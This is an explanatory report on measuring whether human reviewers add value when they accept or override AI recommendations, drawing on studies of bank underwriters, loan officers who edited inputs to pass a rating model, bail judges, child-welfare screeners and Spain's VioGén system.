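The selective labels problem limits what the bank can find out, because it sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it makes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a microlender that could check its AI system's predictions where the system was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient.

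| Model recommends | Underwriter decides | Kind of decision | Does the bank see repayment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Agreement | Yes |
| Decline | Approve | Low-side override | Yes |
| Approve | Decline | High-side override | No |
| Decline | Decline | Agreement | No |

The bank can at least work out the best and worst cases for following the model every time. Suppose the model recommended approving 8,000 applicants, and underwriters approved 7,840 and declined 160. Of the 7,840 borrowers, 392 defaulted. If the bank had also lent to the other 160, between none and all of them would have defaulted, so the total would have been between 392 and 552 defaults, or 4.9% to 6.9% of the 8,000.

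This range is narrow because underwriters made few high-side overrides. D'Amour shows that, when only one set of decisions is available, the width depends on the share of applicants whom the AI would accept and people decline. A bank can therefore know fairly well how its model would perform alone without knowing whether any of the 160 refusals prevented a default or turned away a good customer.

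*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which the outcomes of approved applicants can stand in for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with similar files. Approval must be unrelated to the outcome among applicants with the same recorded data, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval.

Underwriting tends to violate both conditions. An underwriter declines the applicant with the invented employer because of a telephone call whose result isn't in the data, so approved applicants with matching files are safer than he is. If the bank records the result of the call, the data then violate the second condition, because no underwriter approves anyone with an invented employer. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases people find very easy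 to reject never appear in the data with an outcome. So the more consistently underwriters reject a kind of applicant, the less the bank can learn about whether those rejections are right.

### Two hundred low-side overrides

Low-side overrides are easier to judge, but their results can still have several explanations. Suppose underwriters approved 200 applicants whom the model would have declined. The model estimated their average default risk at 15%, which implies 30 defaults. By the time all the loans had ended, 18 borrowers, or 9%, had defaulted. The underwriters may have chosen well or been lucky, or the model may have overestimated the risk.

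Luck is the easiest explanation to check. If the true risk was 15% and the borrowers' defaults were independent, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 5, and the chance of 18 or fewer defaults would be about 0.8%. But borrowers share an economy, and a good year helps them all. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two borrowers' defaults, the standard deviation rises to almost 9 and the chance of so few defaults rises to roughly 9%, which makes luck unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

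Poor calibration is harder to rule out. If applicants to whom the model assigns a 15% chance of default actually default at a rate of 10%, the bank should have expected 20 defaults among the 200, and 18 could easily have occurred even if the underwriters had chosen those applicants at random. The bank can't check this against the repayment records of the other applicants at 15%, because it declined them.

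A bank can check the model's accuracy just below the cutoff, using applicants whom the system approved automatically. Suppose the cutoff is a 10% estimated risk of default, and applicants with estimates around 9% default at a rate of 6%. The model then overstates their risk by half, and the same error at 15% would fully explain the underwriters' success with applicants they approved above the cutoff. If the applicants with estimates around 9% default at a rate of 9%, the model is accurate just below the cutoff, and the underwriters' skill becomes a more plausible explanation. This doesn't prove skill, because the model could still be wrong at 15%.

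The bank could make a cleaner comparison by approving a random sample of similar applicants, as the lender Monedo did, but this costs money. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $500 and a default costs it $4,500, so it breaks even at a 10% default rate. If the bank approved 200 applicants at random and 30 defaulted, it would lose $50,000. Even then, if the two groups were equally risky, a difference as large as that between 18 and 30 defaults would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

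The underwriters may also have made the loans safer by approving smaller amounts or asking for a guarantor. Fewer borrowers would then default even if the underwriters were no better than the model at judging who would repay. The bank should recalculate the expected defaults for the terms it actually gave. If the model can't do that, the bank should put overrides with changed terms in a separate group.

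Underwriters can choose borrowers better than the model predicts and still lose the bank money. At the same prices, the 200 overrides earned the bank $10,000 from 182 repaid loans and 18 defaults. With 24 defaults, the bank would have lost $20,000, even though the model had predicted 30. A simple count of correct decisions would still have made those overrides look good, since 176 of the 200 borrowers would have repaid. Hullman and colleagues object to such counts partly because this method treats all mistakes as equally costly.

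### Comparing decision-makers despite missing outcomes

Several methods extract more information from incomplete outcome data, but each requires an assumption. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes contraction, which uses the outcomes of a lenient decision-maker's approvals to test how a model would have performed at a stricter decision-maker's approval rate.

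Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to a lenient underwriter and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient underwriter approves 800, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 48 default. The bank then takes the lenient underwriter's 800 borrowers, removes the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest, and counts the defaults among the remaining 600. If 36 of them defaulted, the model looks better than the strict underwriter at choosing whom to reject.

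The comparison needs random assignment, or something close to it, because otherwise the two underwriters may have seen different kinds of applicants. Many banks can't use it because they send difficult files to senior staff. The method also can't test an approval rate higher than the lenient underwriter's, and it works best if she declines few people whom the model would have approved. It doesn't measure attention either. If both underwriters saw the recommendations, the lenient one may just defer more often when the model recommends approval.

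A bank that wants to know whether recommendations improve its underwriters' decisions can run a trial in which underwriters see the recommendations for some applications but not for others. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that such a trial can measure how much the recommendations change the number of wrong approvals and the number of wrong declines, even though nobody sees whether declined applicants would have repaid.

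This works because random assignment gives both groups about the same number of would-be defaulters. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. Without recommendations, underwriters approve 700, of whom 56 default. With recommendations, they approve 720, of whom 50 default. If each group contains N people who would default on a loan, underwriters turned away N − 56 of them without recommendations and N − 50 with recommendations, which is six more whatever N is. They also approved 670 good borrowers with recommendations instead of 644, so they wrongly declined 26 fewer. In a real trial of this size, a difference of six defaults could easily be due to chance.

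The result depends on the assumptions that an approved applicant's chance of default is the same however the underwriter reached the decision, and that the decision on one applicant doesn't affect another's outcome. The first assumption would fail if recommendations also led underwriters to offer smaller loans. The trial also can't establish exactly how the model would perform alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on its performance. These can be tighter than the bounds from contraction because they combine the outcomes from both groups.

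### Testing for human expertise

None of these comparisons directly answers the question that the erratic underwriter raised, which is whether people's decisions contain information or only noise. Alur and colleagues devised a test for it. If a reviewer adds nothing to the recorded data, then among applicants with identical data, her decisions should be unrelated to their outcomes. The test looks for evidence against this:

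1. Find pairs of cases with the same recorded data, or nearly the same.
2. Count the errors in the real decisions.
3. Swap the two decisions within each pair with a probability of one half, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, say 1,000.
5. See how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the reviewer probably knows something that the data leave out.

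Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient to hospital, and the researchers compared their decisions with a standard risk score based on nine patient characteristics. Measured by simple accuracy, the doctors were right for 55% of patients, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%.

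Yet the doctors knew something. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, there were 42 in which swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors and two in which it would have removed them. If the doctors had only been guessing, the split would have been about even. The score leaves out, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. The low accuracy largely reflected caution, since the doctors admitted 86% of patients and missed very few who needed care. (The rule with a cutoff of 7 missed 27% of them.)

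This suggests that a bank shouldn't dismiss its underwriters just because the model has a better record on average. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use human judgement only to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm. They found that people could improve predictions for some cases even where algorithms were better overall, and that those cases could be identified in advance.

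The test needs a lot of data, because only pairs with different decisions and different outcomes count. In the hospital, that was 44 pairs in 1,000. The test also becomes harder to run as the number of recorded variables grows, since few applicants match on all of them. A bank can avoid this problem by matching applicants only on the model's estimate of default risk. The test then shows whether underwriters add anything to that estimate, though they might do so only by using recorded data that the model handles badly.

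Missing outcomes are a bigger obstacle in lending. The researchers could see whether a patient the doctors had sent home came back within 30 days, but a bank has no repayment record for applicants it declines. It could ask underwriters for a blind opinion on loans it will make anyway, and test whether the borrowers they would have declined default more often than matched borrowers they would have approved. This test would cover only applicants the bank accepts.

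Alur and colleagues also assume that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome, but an underwriter who alters the terms of a loan may well change it. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to a similar case, in which US college advisers used software that flagged at-risk students and then chose how to help them. They identified five kinds of help that were related to students' results in ways the recorded data didn't explain. But they proved that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Observational data alone can't establish that an expert gave the right help to the right person.

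The advisers' written notes supported the statistical result because they mentioned things like money troubles and career plans. Underwriters' notes could do the same for a bank. If the loans underwriters approved against the model did well, and their notes describe a new contract or a return from parental leave, the evidence of skill is stronger than the default rate alone would provide.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

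Researchers who study AI advice often say that people rely on it appropriately if they follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. This standard is better than counting agreements, but Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition mixes up two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too seldom, or may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

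Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person's first judgement differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. It is 80% in the blind-review example above, where 160 of 200 disagreements disappeared, assuming reviewers never abandoned a first judgement that matched the model's. Guo and colleagues then compare actual decisions with the best decisions anyone could have made from the same information.

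Suppose two underwriters, Maria and Tom, each disagree with the model on 100 files. In 50 of these, the applicant is salaried and the model is right 90% of the time. In the other 50, the applicant is self-employed and the underwriter is right 80% of the time. The best policy is for each underwriter to follow the model on salaried applicants and their own judgement on self-employed ones, which gives 45 + 40 = 85 correct decisions. Always following the model gives 45 + 10 = 55.

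Maria follows the model on half the files of each type. Her reliance level of 50% matches that of the best policy, but she gets 50 decisions right, fewer than if she had always followed the model. Tom follows the model on all the salaried applicants and on 40 of the self-employed. His reliance level is 90%, far too high, and he gets 61 right. Guo and colleagues would call Maria's shortfall discrimination loss, because she can't tell when the model is likely to be wrong. They would call Tom's reliance loss, because he follows the model too often, although he chooses when to follow it as well as anyone could at that level of reliance.

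Telling Maria to disagree more often would not help her, but teaching her where the model is weak might. Guo and colleagues found the same problem in a real experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected overreliance. In the new analysis, following the AI too often lowered participants' performance only a little, much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

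To use this framework, a bank needs each reviewer's first judgement, the correct answer and the cost of each kind of error. Experimenters have all three because they choose the questions. A lender has reviewers' first judgements only if it collects them blind, and it often can't learn the correct answer because of selective labels. The framework is easier to apply to figures that AI extracts from documents, since someone can look up the correct answer.

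### Attention, accuracy and authority

A bank that asks whether its oversight is real may be asking whether reviewers pay attention, whether they are right, or whether they can change decisions. The answers to these questions can differ. An erratic underwriter can read every file and still make the decisions worse. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation from an excellent model makes very few mistakes, but would not catch any mistakes the model makes.

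*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by its results: it makes harm, including harm caused by human intervention, less frequent and less severe. The erratic underwriter does not meet that standard, however hard she works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside correction rates. Results alone are not enough either, because in a year when the model made no serious errors, a bank couldn't tell from its results whether anyone was ready to catch one.

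Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a reviewer who lacks it can appear to defer to the model. Suppose an underwriter reads 1,000 files and wants to reverse 40 recommendations, but her manager refuses 38 of the changes. The log shows two overrides and 99.8% agreement. In blind review she agrees with the model 96% of the time, so the formula gives (0.998 − 0.96) ÷ 0.04, or 95% deference, even though she tried to reverse every recommendation she disagreed with. To avoid blaming her, the bank has to log the overrides that reviewers propose as well as those that take effect.

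Formal permission to override may not be enough for effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites work that requires an overseer to have causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding shouldn't damage reviewers' careers where the employer measures how many cases they complete. If documenting overrides makes an underwriter fall behind, she may spot an error in a recommendation and approve it anyway.

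## Evidence from lending records and other systems in use

An underwriter who disagrees with a model can sometimes change the information it uses instead of overriding it. Loan officers at one large European bank did this often enough to affect default rates, and the bank's official systems kept no record of it.

### Changing the inputs until the model approves

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at one bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), based partly on income, expenses, assets and debts that the loan officer typed in. The system rejected anyone rated worse than a cutoff. Officers couldn't override the rejection, but they could edit the applicant's details and request a new rating. They requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83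 per application.

On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 in debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch worse than the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

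The bank's official systems kept only the last rating, so this loan counts there as agreement with the model. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts only because a little-used risk management system had archived them, which most loan officers didn't know.

The officers had a reason to keep trying, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary that depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis but left the officers' targets unchanged. Before the change, the number of attempts jumped for applications that at first just missed the old cutoff. Afterwards, the jump moved to the new cutoff, where applications that started at 12 averaged 2.76 attempts, compared with 1.93 for those that started at 11.

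At the cutoff, loans with many attempts defaulted more often than other loans with the same final rating. The default rates should have been about the same if officers had only been correcting typing errors or adding income that customers remembered later.

| Period | Loans compared | Defaults within 12 months, one or two attempts | Defaults within 12 months, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
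| May to December 2008 | All | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| May to December 2008 | Final rating of 14, the cutoff | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | All | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | Final rating of 11, the cutoff | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Berg and colleagues found that the difference was significant only at the cutoff, where a small edit turns a rejection into a loan. If it arose because applicants with complicated finances need more corrections and are also riskier, it should appear at every rating. Defaults were also higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, and when they had reduced the applicant's debts or costs. Officers can reduce a debt by leaving it out, but they need a document to add income. These results make manipulation a much better explanation than correction, although they don't identify which loans involved it.

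The edits also damage the data that a bank would use to check its model. If an applicant who should be rated 12 is recorded as 11 and then defaults, her default counts against the model's estimate for rating 11. The bank may conclude that the model underestimates the risk of such borrowers when the debt figure was wrong. To avoid this, it needs to record every attempt, including the time and the fields that changed. It can then look for officers whose edits mostly reduce debts, take a minute or two, and stop as soon as the application passes.

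The default rates in the table come from a rating system used during the financial crisis, so a bank shouldn't expect the same numbers today. But the incentive to edit could arise with any type of model if staff gain from approvals and can change the inputs. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, again found significant manipulation. A bank that takes income and debts directly from account records gives its officers less to edit. At the bank in the study, officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers couldn't alter.

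### Pay and authority

The same loan officer may use discretion differently when the bank changes what it pays for. In *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Origination rates rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%. The officers also gained more influence over which loans the lender approved.

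A 28% rise would take a default rate of 4% to about 5.1%. A bank that saw such a rise among its low-side overrides might blame its underwriters' judgement or its model, even if a new bonus scheme had caused it. The log of model versions and cutoffs should therefore also record changes in pay and targets.

More authority can also improve lending. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more responsibility for lending decisions. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that internal risk ratings then predicted interest rates and loan outcomes better. Ratings also tracked outcomes more closely when the loan officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together longer. One explanation is that people gather better information when they are responsible for the result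 and know the colleague who will read it.

This evidence is more than 20 years old and concerns the quality of internal ratings, not departures from an AI's recommendation. China had also just joined the World Trade Organization, so other changes in the economy may have contributed to the result. The study is still a counterexample to the idea that lending gets worse whenever loan officers have more say.

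### A claim about lenders that comes from a study of judges

Sargeant and colleagues write that empirical evidence shows that most lender overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. They conclude that a bank shouldn't expect overrides of uncertain rejections to help under-represented applicants. The only source they cite for this evidence is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied bail judges and contains no data on loans.

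The study covers 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release a defendant before trial, between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended release or detention. Judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, the equivalent of a low-side override in lending. They detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, the equivalent of a high-side override. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations.

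Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct, meaning how many released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again before their case ended. They then asked whether the misconduct rate would have been lower if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as a given judge. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge may override the algorithm to release more people, without disagreeing about who is risky.

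As in lending, some outcomes are missing, because a detained defendant can't miss a court date. The researchers got round this by using the fact that the court assigned judges almost at random within each shift:

1. They took all the defendants whom the algorithm would release at a given cutoff.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of these defendants whom the judge released, and the misconduct rate among them.
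3. They drew a line through the results for all the judges and extended it to a judge who releases everyone in the group.
4. The misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained.
5. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs, so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

At a release rate of just over 80%, the estimated misconduct rate under the algorithm was 13.8%. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 17% of them committed misconduct, the algorithm would have performed better.

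By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overall, they raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 41% to 97%. The 69% is also a share of judges rather than overrides, so it doesn't quite support the sentence in Sargeant and colleagues even for bail.

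The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and the differences don't seem to be due to luck alone. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was 1 point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

The most important result for measuring oversight is that the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A bank that compared underwriters like these by override rate would probably see no difference between them, even if it separated firm recommendations from uncertain ones. The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could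 afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

High override rates may be a bad sign in some workplaces. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li which found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. Among the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, override rates had no significant relationship to skill. A bank would have to measure this relationship among its own staff before using override rates to judge quality.

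The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to underwriters. These judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. An underwriter who can call an employer or ask for a bank statement has a better chance of learning something new. The law also gave the judges a single aim, whereas a bank may approve a risky loan because the price covers the risk or the customer has other business with it. On the other hand, some underwriters have sales targets, which give them a reason to approve bad loans, and the judges had no similar incentive.

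The algorithm was a simple points system from 2016, but it predicted misconduct nearly as well as a gradient boosting model, so the comparison is less dated than it sounds. A newer model with more data could still change how many people outperform the algorithm.

Outside pressure can also change how often people follow recommendations without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges soon returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct rates barely changed. A bank might see something similar in the weeks before an inspection, so it should be careful about using those weeks as a baseline.

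### Who benefits when people override

The remark about already advantaged groups probably refers to the bail study's results on race. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Only about a third of the judges had a smaller gap in release rates between the two groups than the algorithm did. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to treat the groups more equally.

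A gap between two groups can arise even if no reviewer treats them differently. Albright (2023) studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The recommendations also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an earlier version of this work, which found that judges in whiter counties complied more. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants, so location was only part of the explanation.

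The same could happen across a bank's branches. Suppose the model recommends approving 1,000 white and 1,000 Black borderline applicants. Underwriters at one branch accept 95% of these recommendations and those at another accept 80%, whatever the applicant's race. If 800 of the white applicants and 200 of the Black applicants go to the first branch, and the rest to the second, the bank approves 92% of the white applicants and 83% of the Black ones. Comparing approval rates within each branch would show no difference by race. Retraining individual underwriters to treat people equally would not close this gap, so a bank needs to compare override rates both within branches and across the whole bank.

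The model may also favour one group before anyone reviews its recommendations. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 on a US online platform that approved and priced loans without human involvement. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. The platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses, so some borrowers will have been put in the wrong group.

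Coots and colleagues traced the differences partly to poor calibration. When they built their own model from the lender's data, it overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. They couldn't test the lender's own risk score directly because the lender had withheld it.

These loans involved no overrides, but they affect how a bank should interpret its own overrides. If underwriters approve more women than men against the model's recommendation, they may be favouring women or correcting the model's overestimate of women's risk. The bank can't tell which from the override rates, so it first has to check the model's calibration for each group.

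Comparing default rates between groups can mislead as well. An underwriter might approve every rejected applicant whose risk of default she believes is below 15%. If the men she approves mostly have a risk of about 11% and the women about 14%, the women will default more often, although she applied the same standard to everyone. Coots and colleagues compare profits instead, because a lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return from each group. This works only if the interest rate reflects the borrower's risk. At a bank that charges every borrower the same rate, profits would differ between groups for the same reason default rates do.

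### Staff who saw the wrong score

Unlike the researchers in these studies, De-Arteaga and colleagues had a set of recommendations they knew to be wrong, because of a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help staff on a child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. The tool showed a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, which staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval.

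For a time, database errors replaced some of the inputs with zeros, so staff saw the wrong score for some families. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool existed.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls marked as mandatory and 57% of the calls marked only because of the fault. They were therefore somewhat more likely to reject a recommendation when it was wrong, even though rejecting it took extra work, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

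Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that staff had noticed real problems. When the displayed score was too high, staff showed such a clear pattern only in the highest-risk group.

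The direction of the errors people catch may vary by job. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received mistaken sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow ones that were too lenient. A bank can't assume that underwriters who notice when the model is too optimistic will also notice when it is too pessimistic.

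A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have calculated with the right data, whether or not it was accurate about the child. Some scores also differed because the records had changed since the call, for instance when someone identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of these changes, the recalculated score would partly reflect the staff's decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the database errors.

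They suggest two reasons why staff coped so well. Staff could still look up the original records, so they could see a family's history even when the tool had set it to zero. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Underwriters who can open the credit file and bank statements are in a similar position, unlike new recruits who have never assessed an application without the model, or underwriters who see only a score and an AI-written summary.

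A bank can repeat this analysis when it finds a fault in its own data. Suppose savings balances went missing for three months, during which underwriters reviewed 2,000 applications. The bank reruns the model with the right balances and finds that 100 recommendations would have changed. If underwriters overrode 30 of those and 76 of the other 1,900, they rejected 30% of the faulty recommendations and 4% of the rest. With only 100 faulty cases, the 95% interval for the 30% is about 22% to 40%. Comparing the two rates is far more informative about oversight than the overall override rate of 5.3%, and it doesn't require repayment data. The bank must, however, have stored both the inputs the model used and the documents the underwriter could see.

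### Police officers and VioGén

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence faces from her partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The officer can raise the level. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases, so in practice the system decides how much protection each woman gets.

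The 95% figure may be much older than the audit, which Eticas began in 2021. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, so it is safest to treat the figure as describing the police and the system at that time.

The figure also doesn't establish that the algorithm decides, because careful officers can agree with a score as often as inattentive ones. Officers also answer the questions that produce the score. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can mark a doubtful warning sign as present, which may raise the risk level before there is a recommendation to override. The recorded agreement would then hide the officer's influence, as it did with the European bank's loan officers, although the motive would be quite different and the answer might well be right.

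Police take on more work when they raise the level. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that higher scores bring patrols and tracking of the aggressor, while women with lower scores mostly get follow-up calls. Eticas found that the system rated 45% of cases "unappreciated". An officer in a busy station may accept a low rating because there is nobody to send. Fraud analysts with a long queue of alerts face similar pressure when a model recommends closing one.

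Eticas also reports that 71 women were killed between 2003 and 2021 after filing a report and not receiving a risk level that brought police protection. These deaths are a strong reason to examine the system, but they can't be used to measure how often officers wrongly accepted its score. The period begins four years before VioGén started in 2007. The total leaves out women who survived another attack and doesn't show how many officers had reason to doubt the score.

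Outcomes are hard to interpret when acting on a score can change them. If the police protect a woman scored as high risk and nothing happens to her, the protection may have worked or the score may have been too high. This problem hardly arises with declined loans, but a bank faces it when it acts on a warning and keeps the customer, for example by cutting a credit limit. If the customer then repays, the bank doesn't know whether she would have defaulted with the higher limit.

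### What a bank can learn from its own records

The bail study illustrates how much missing outcomes can matter. Judges released 83% of defendants, so outcomes were missing for only 17%. Yet when Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values, without using the random assignment of judges, they found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm. When they used the random assignment but extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, they found that at least 87% did worse.

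At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, 48% of applications became loans. The other 52% had no repayment record, some because the customer turned down the offer. A bank like this can't learn much about the applications it rejects just by collecting more years of the same data.

It can learn more from events that changed who got a loan for reasons unrelated to the applicants:

| Event | What the bank can compare | What could still mislead it |
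|---|---|---|
| The bank moves its cutoff | How often staff edit inputs or override just above and below the old and new lines | Pay, targets or the economy may have changed in the same month |
| Software shares out similar files at random | Repayment among borrowers whom lenient and strict underwriters approved | Underwriters may also have changed the loan terms |
| A data fault produces wrong recommendations | Overrides of wrong and right recommendations | Staff may have heard about the fault |

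Assigning files to underwriters at random would help a bank estimate the default rate more for applicants the model would accept than for those it would decline. Underwriters usually approve nearly everyone the model would accept, so the bank could estimate that whole group's default rate fairly well, as the researchers did for the bail algorithm. But if even the most lenient underwriter approves only 15% of the applicants the model would decline, the bank would have to extrapolate from a 15% approval rate to 100%, and its estimate would be close to guesswork.

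Even a randomised trial may not establish the value of human judgement. The college advisers whom Schechtman and colleagues studied were part of a trial at Georgia State University that randomly assigned 1,037 students to standard advising or to a programme with algorithmic alerts and specially trained advisers. The programme raised the graduation rate by 7%. The researchers estimated that two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. But the help each student received within the programme wasn't randomised, so the trial couldn't show that the advisers' choices caused the improvement. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions running the trial to find significant benefits.

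A bank that wants to know whether its high-side overrides prevent defaults would have to randomise the overrides. If underwriters want to decline 160 applicants whom the model accepts, the bank could exclude suspected fraud and lend to a random 40 of the rest. If 12 of the 40 default when the model predicted two, the underwriters clearly had information that the model lacked. If only two default, the underwriters may be turning away good customers, although a sample of 40 is too small to be sure.

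## Experiments on how people respond to AI advice

Few banks will randomise their overrides, because lending to applicants whom underwriters want to decline costs money. Randomising what reviewers see is much cheaper. Researchers have done this with loan specialists, students and admissions officers, and in several of the experiments the researchers knew the right answer to every case. The results conflict, probably mainly because some reviewers had useful information that the AI lacked and others had none.

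### Loan specialists with less information than the model

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran an experiment that closely resembles a bank's review desk. In autumn 2024 they recruited 149 US loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The applications were simplified versions of real ones from Home Credit, a multinational lender. Home Credit had granted all these loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. Participants earned a fee of $16 to $40, plus ten cents each time they approved someone who had repaid or declined someone who hadn't.

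The researchers trained an AI model on Home Credit's repayment data to score each applicant from 0 to 100 for the chance of repaying on time. After ten practice cases, every specialist decided five sets of ten applications, in random order, with a different form of advice for each set.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 68% |
| The application and the AI's score | 70% |
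| The application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| The application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| The application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |
| *For comparison: approving everyone* | 66% |
| *For comparison: always following the AI* | 82% |

Showing specialists the full score raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling them only whether the score was above 50 raised accuracy by six points, although it gave them less information. They also decided about three seconds faster per application than with the full score.

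To explain this, Dreyfuss and Hoong use a standard model of how people combine two sources of evidence. In terms of odds, it amounts to:

final odds of repayment = starting odds × the reviewer's own evidence × (the AI's evidence)^α

The exponent α is the weight the reviewer gives the AI's evidence. It is 1 for someone who weighs the evidence correctly, above 1 for someone with automation bias and below 1 for someone who neglects the AI. Suppose two in three applicants repay, so the odds of repayment start at 2. An underwriter likes the file, which doubles the odds to 4. The AI's evidence should then divide them by 8, leaving odds of 0.5, or a 33% chance of repayment, and she should decline. If her α is 0.5, she divides by only 8^0.5, or about 2.8, arrives at a 59% chance and approves.

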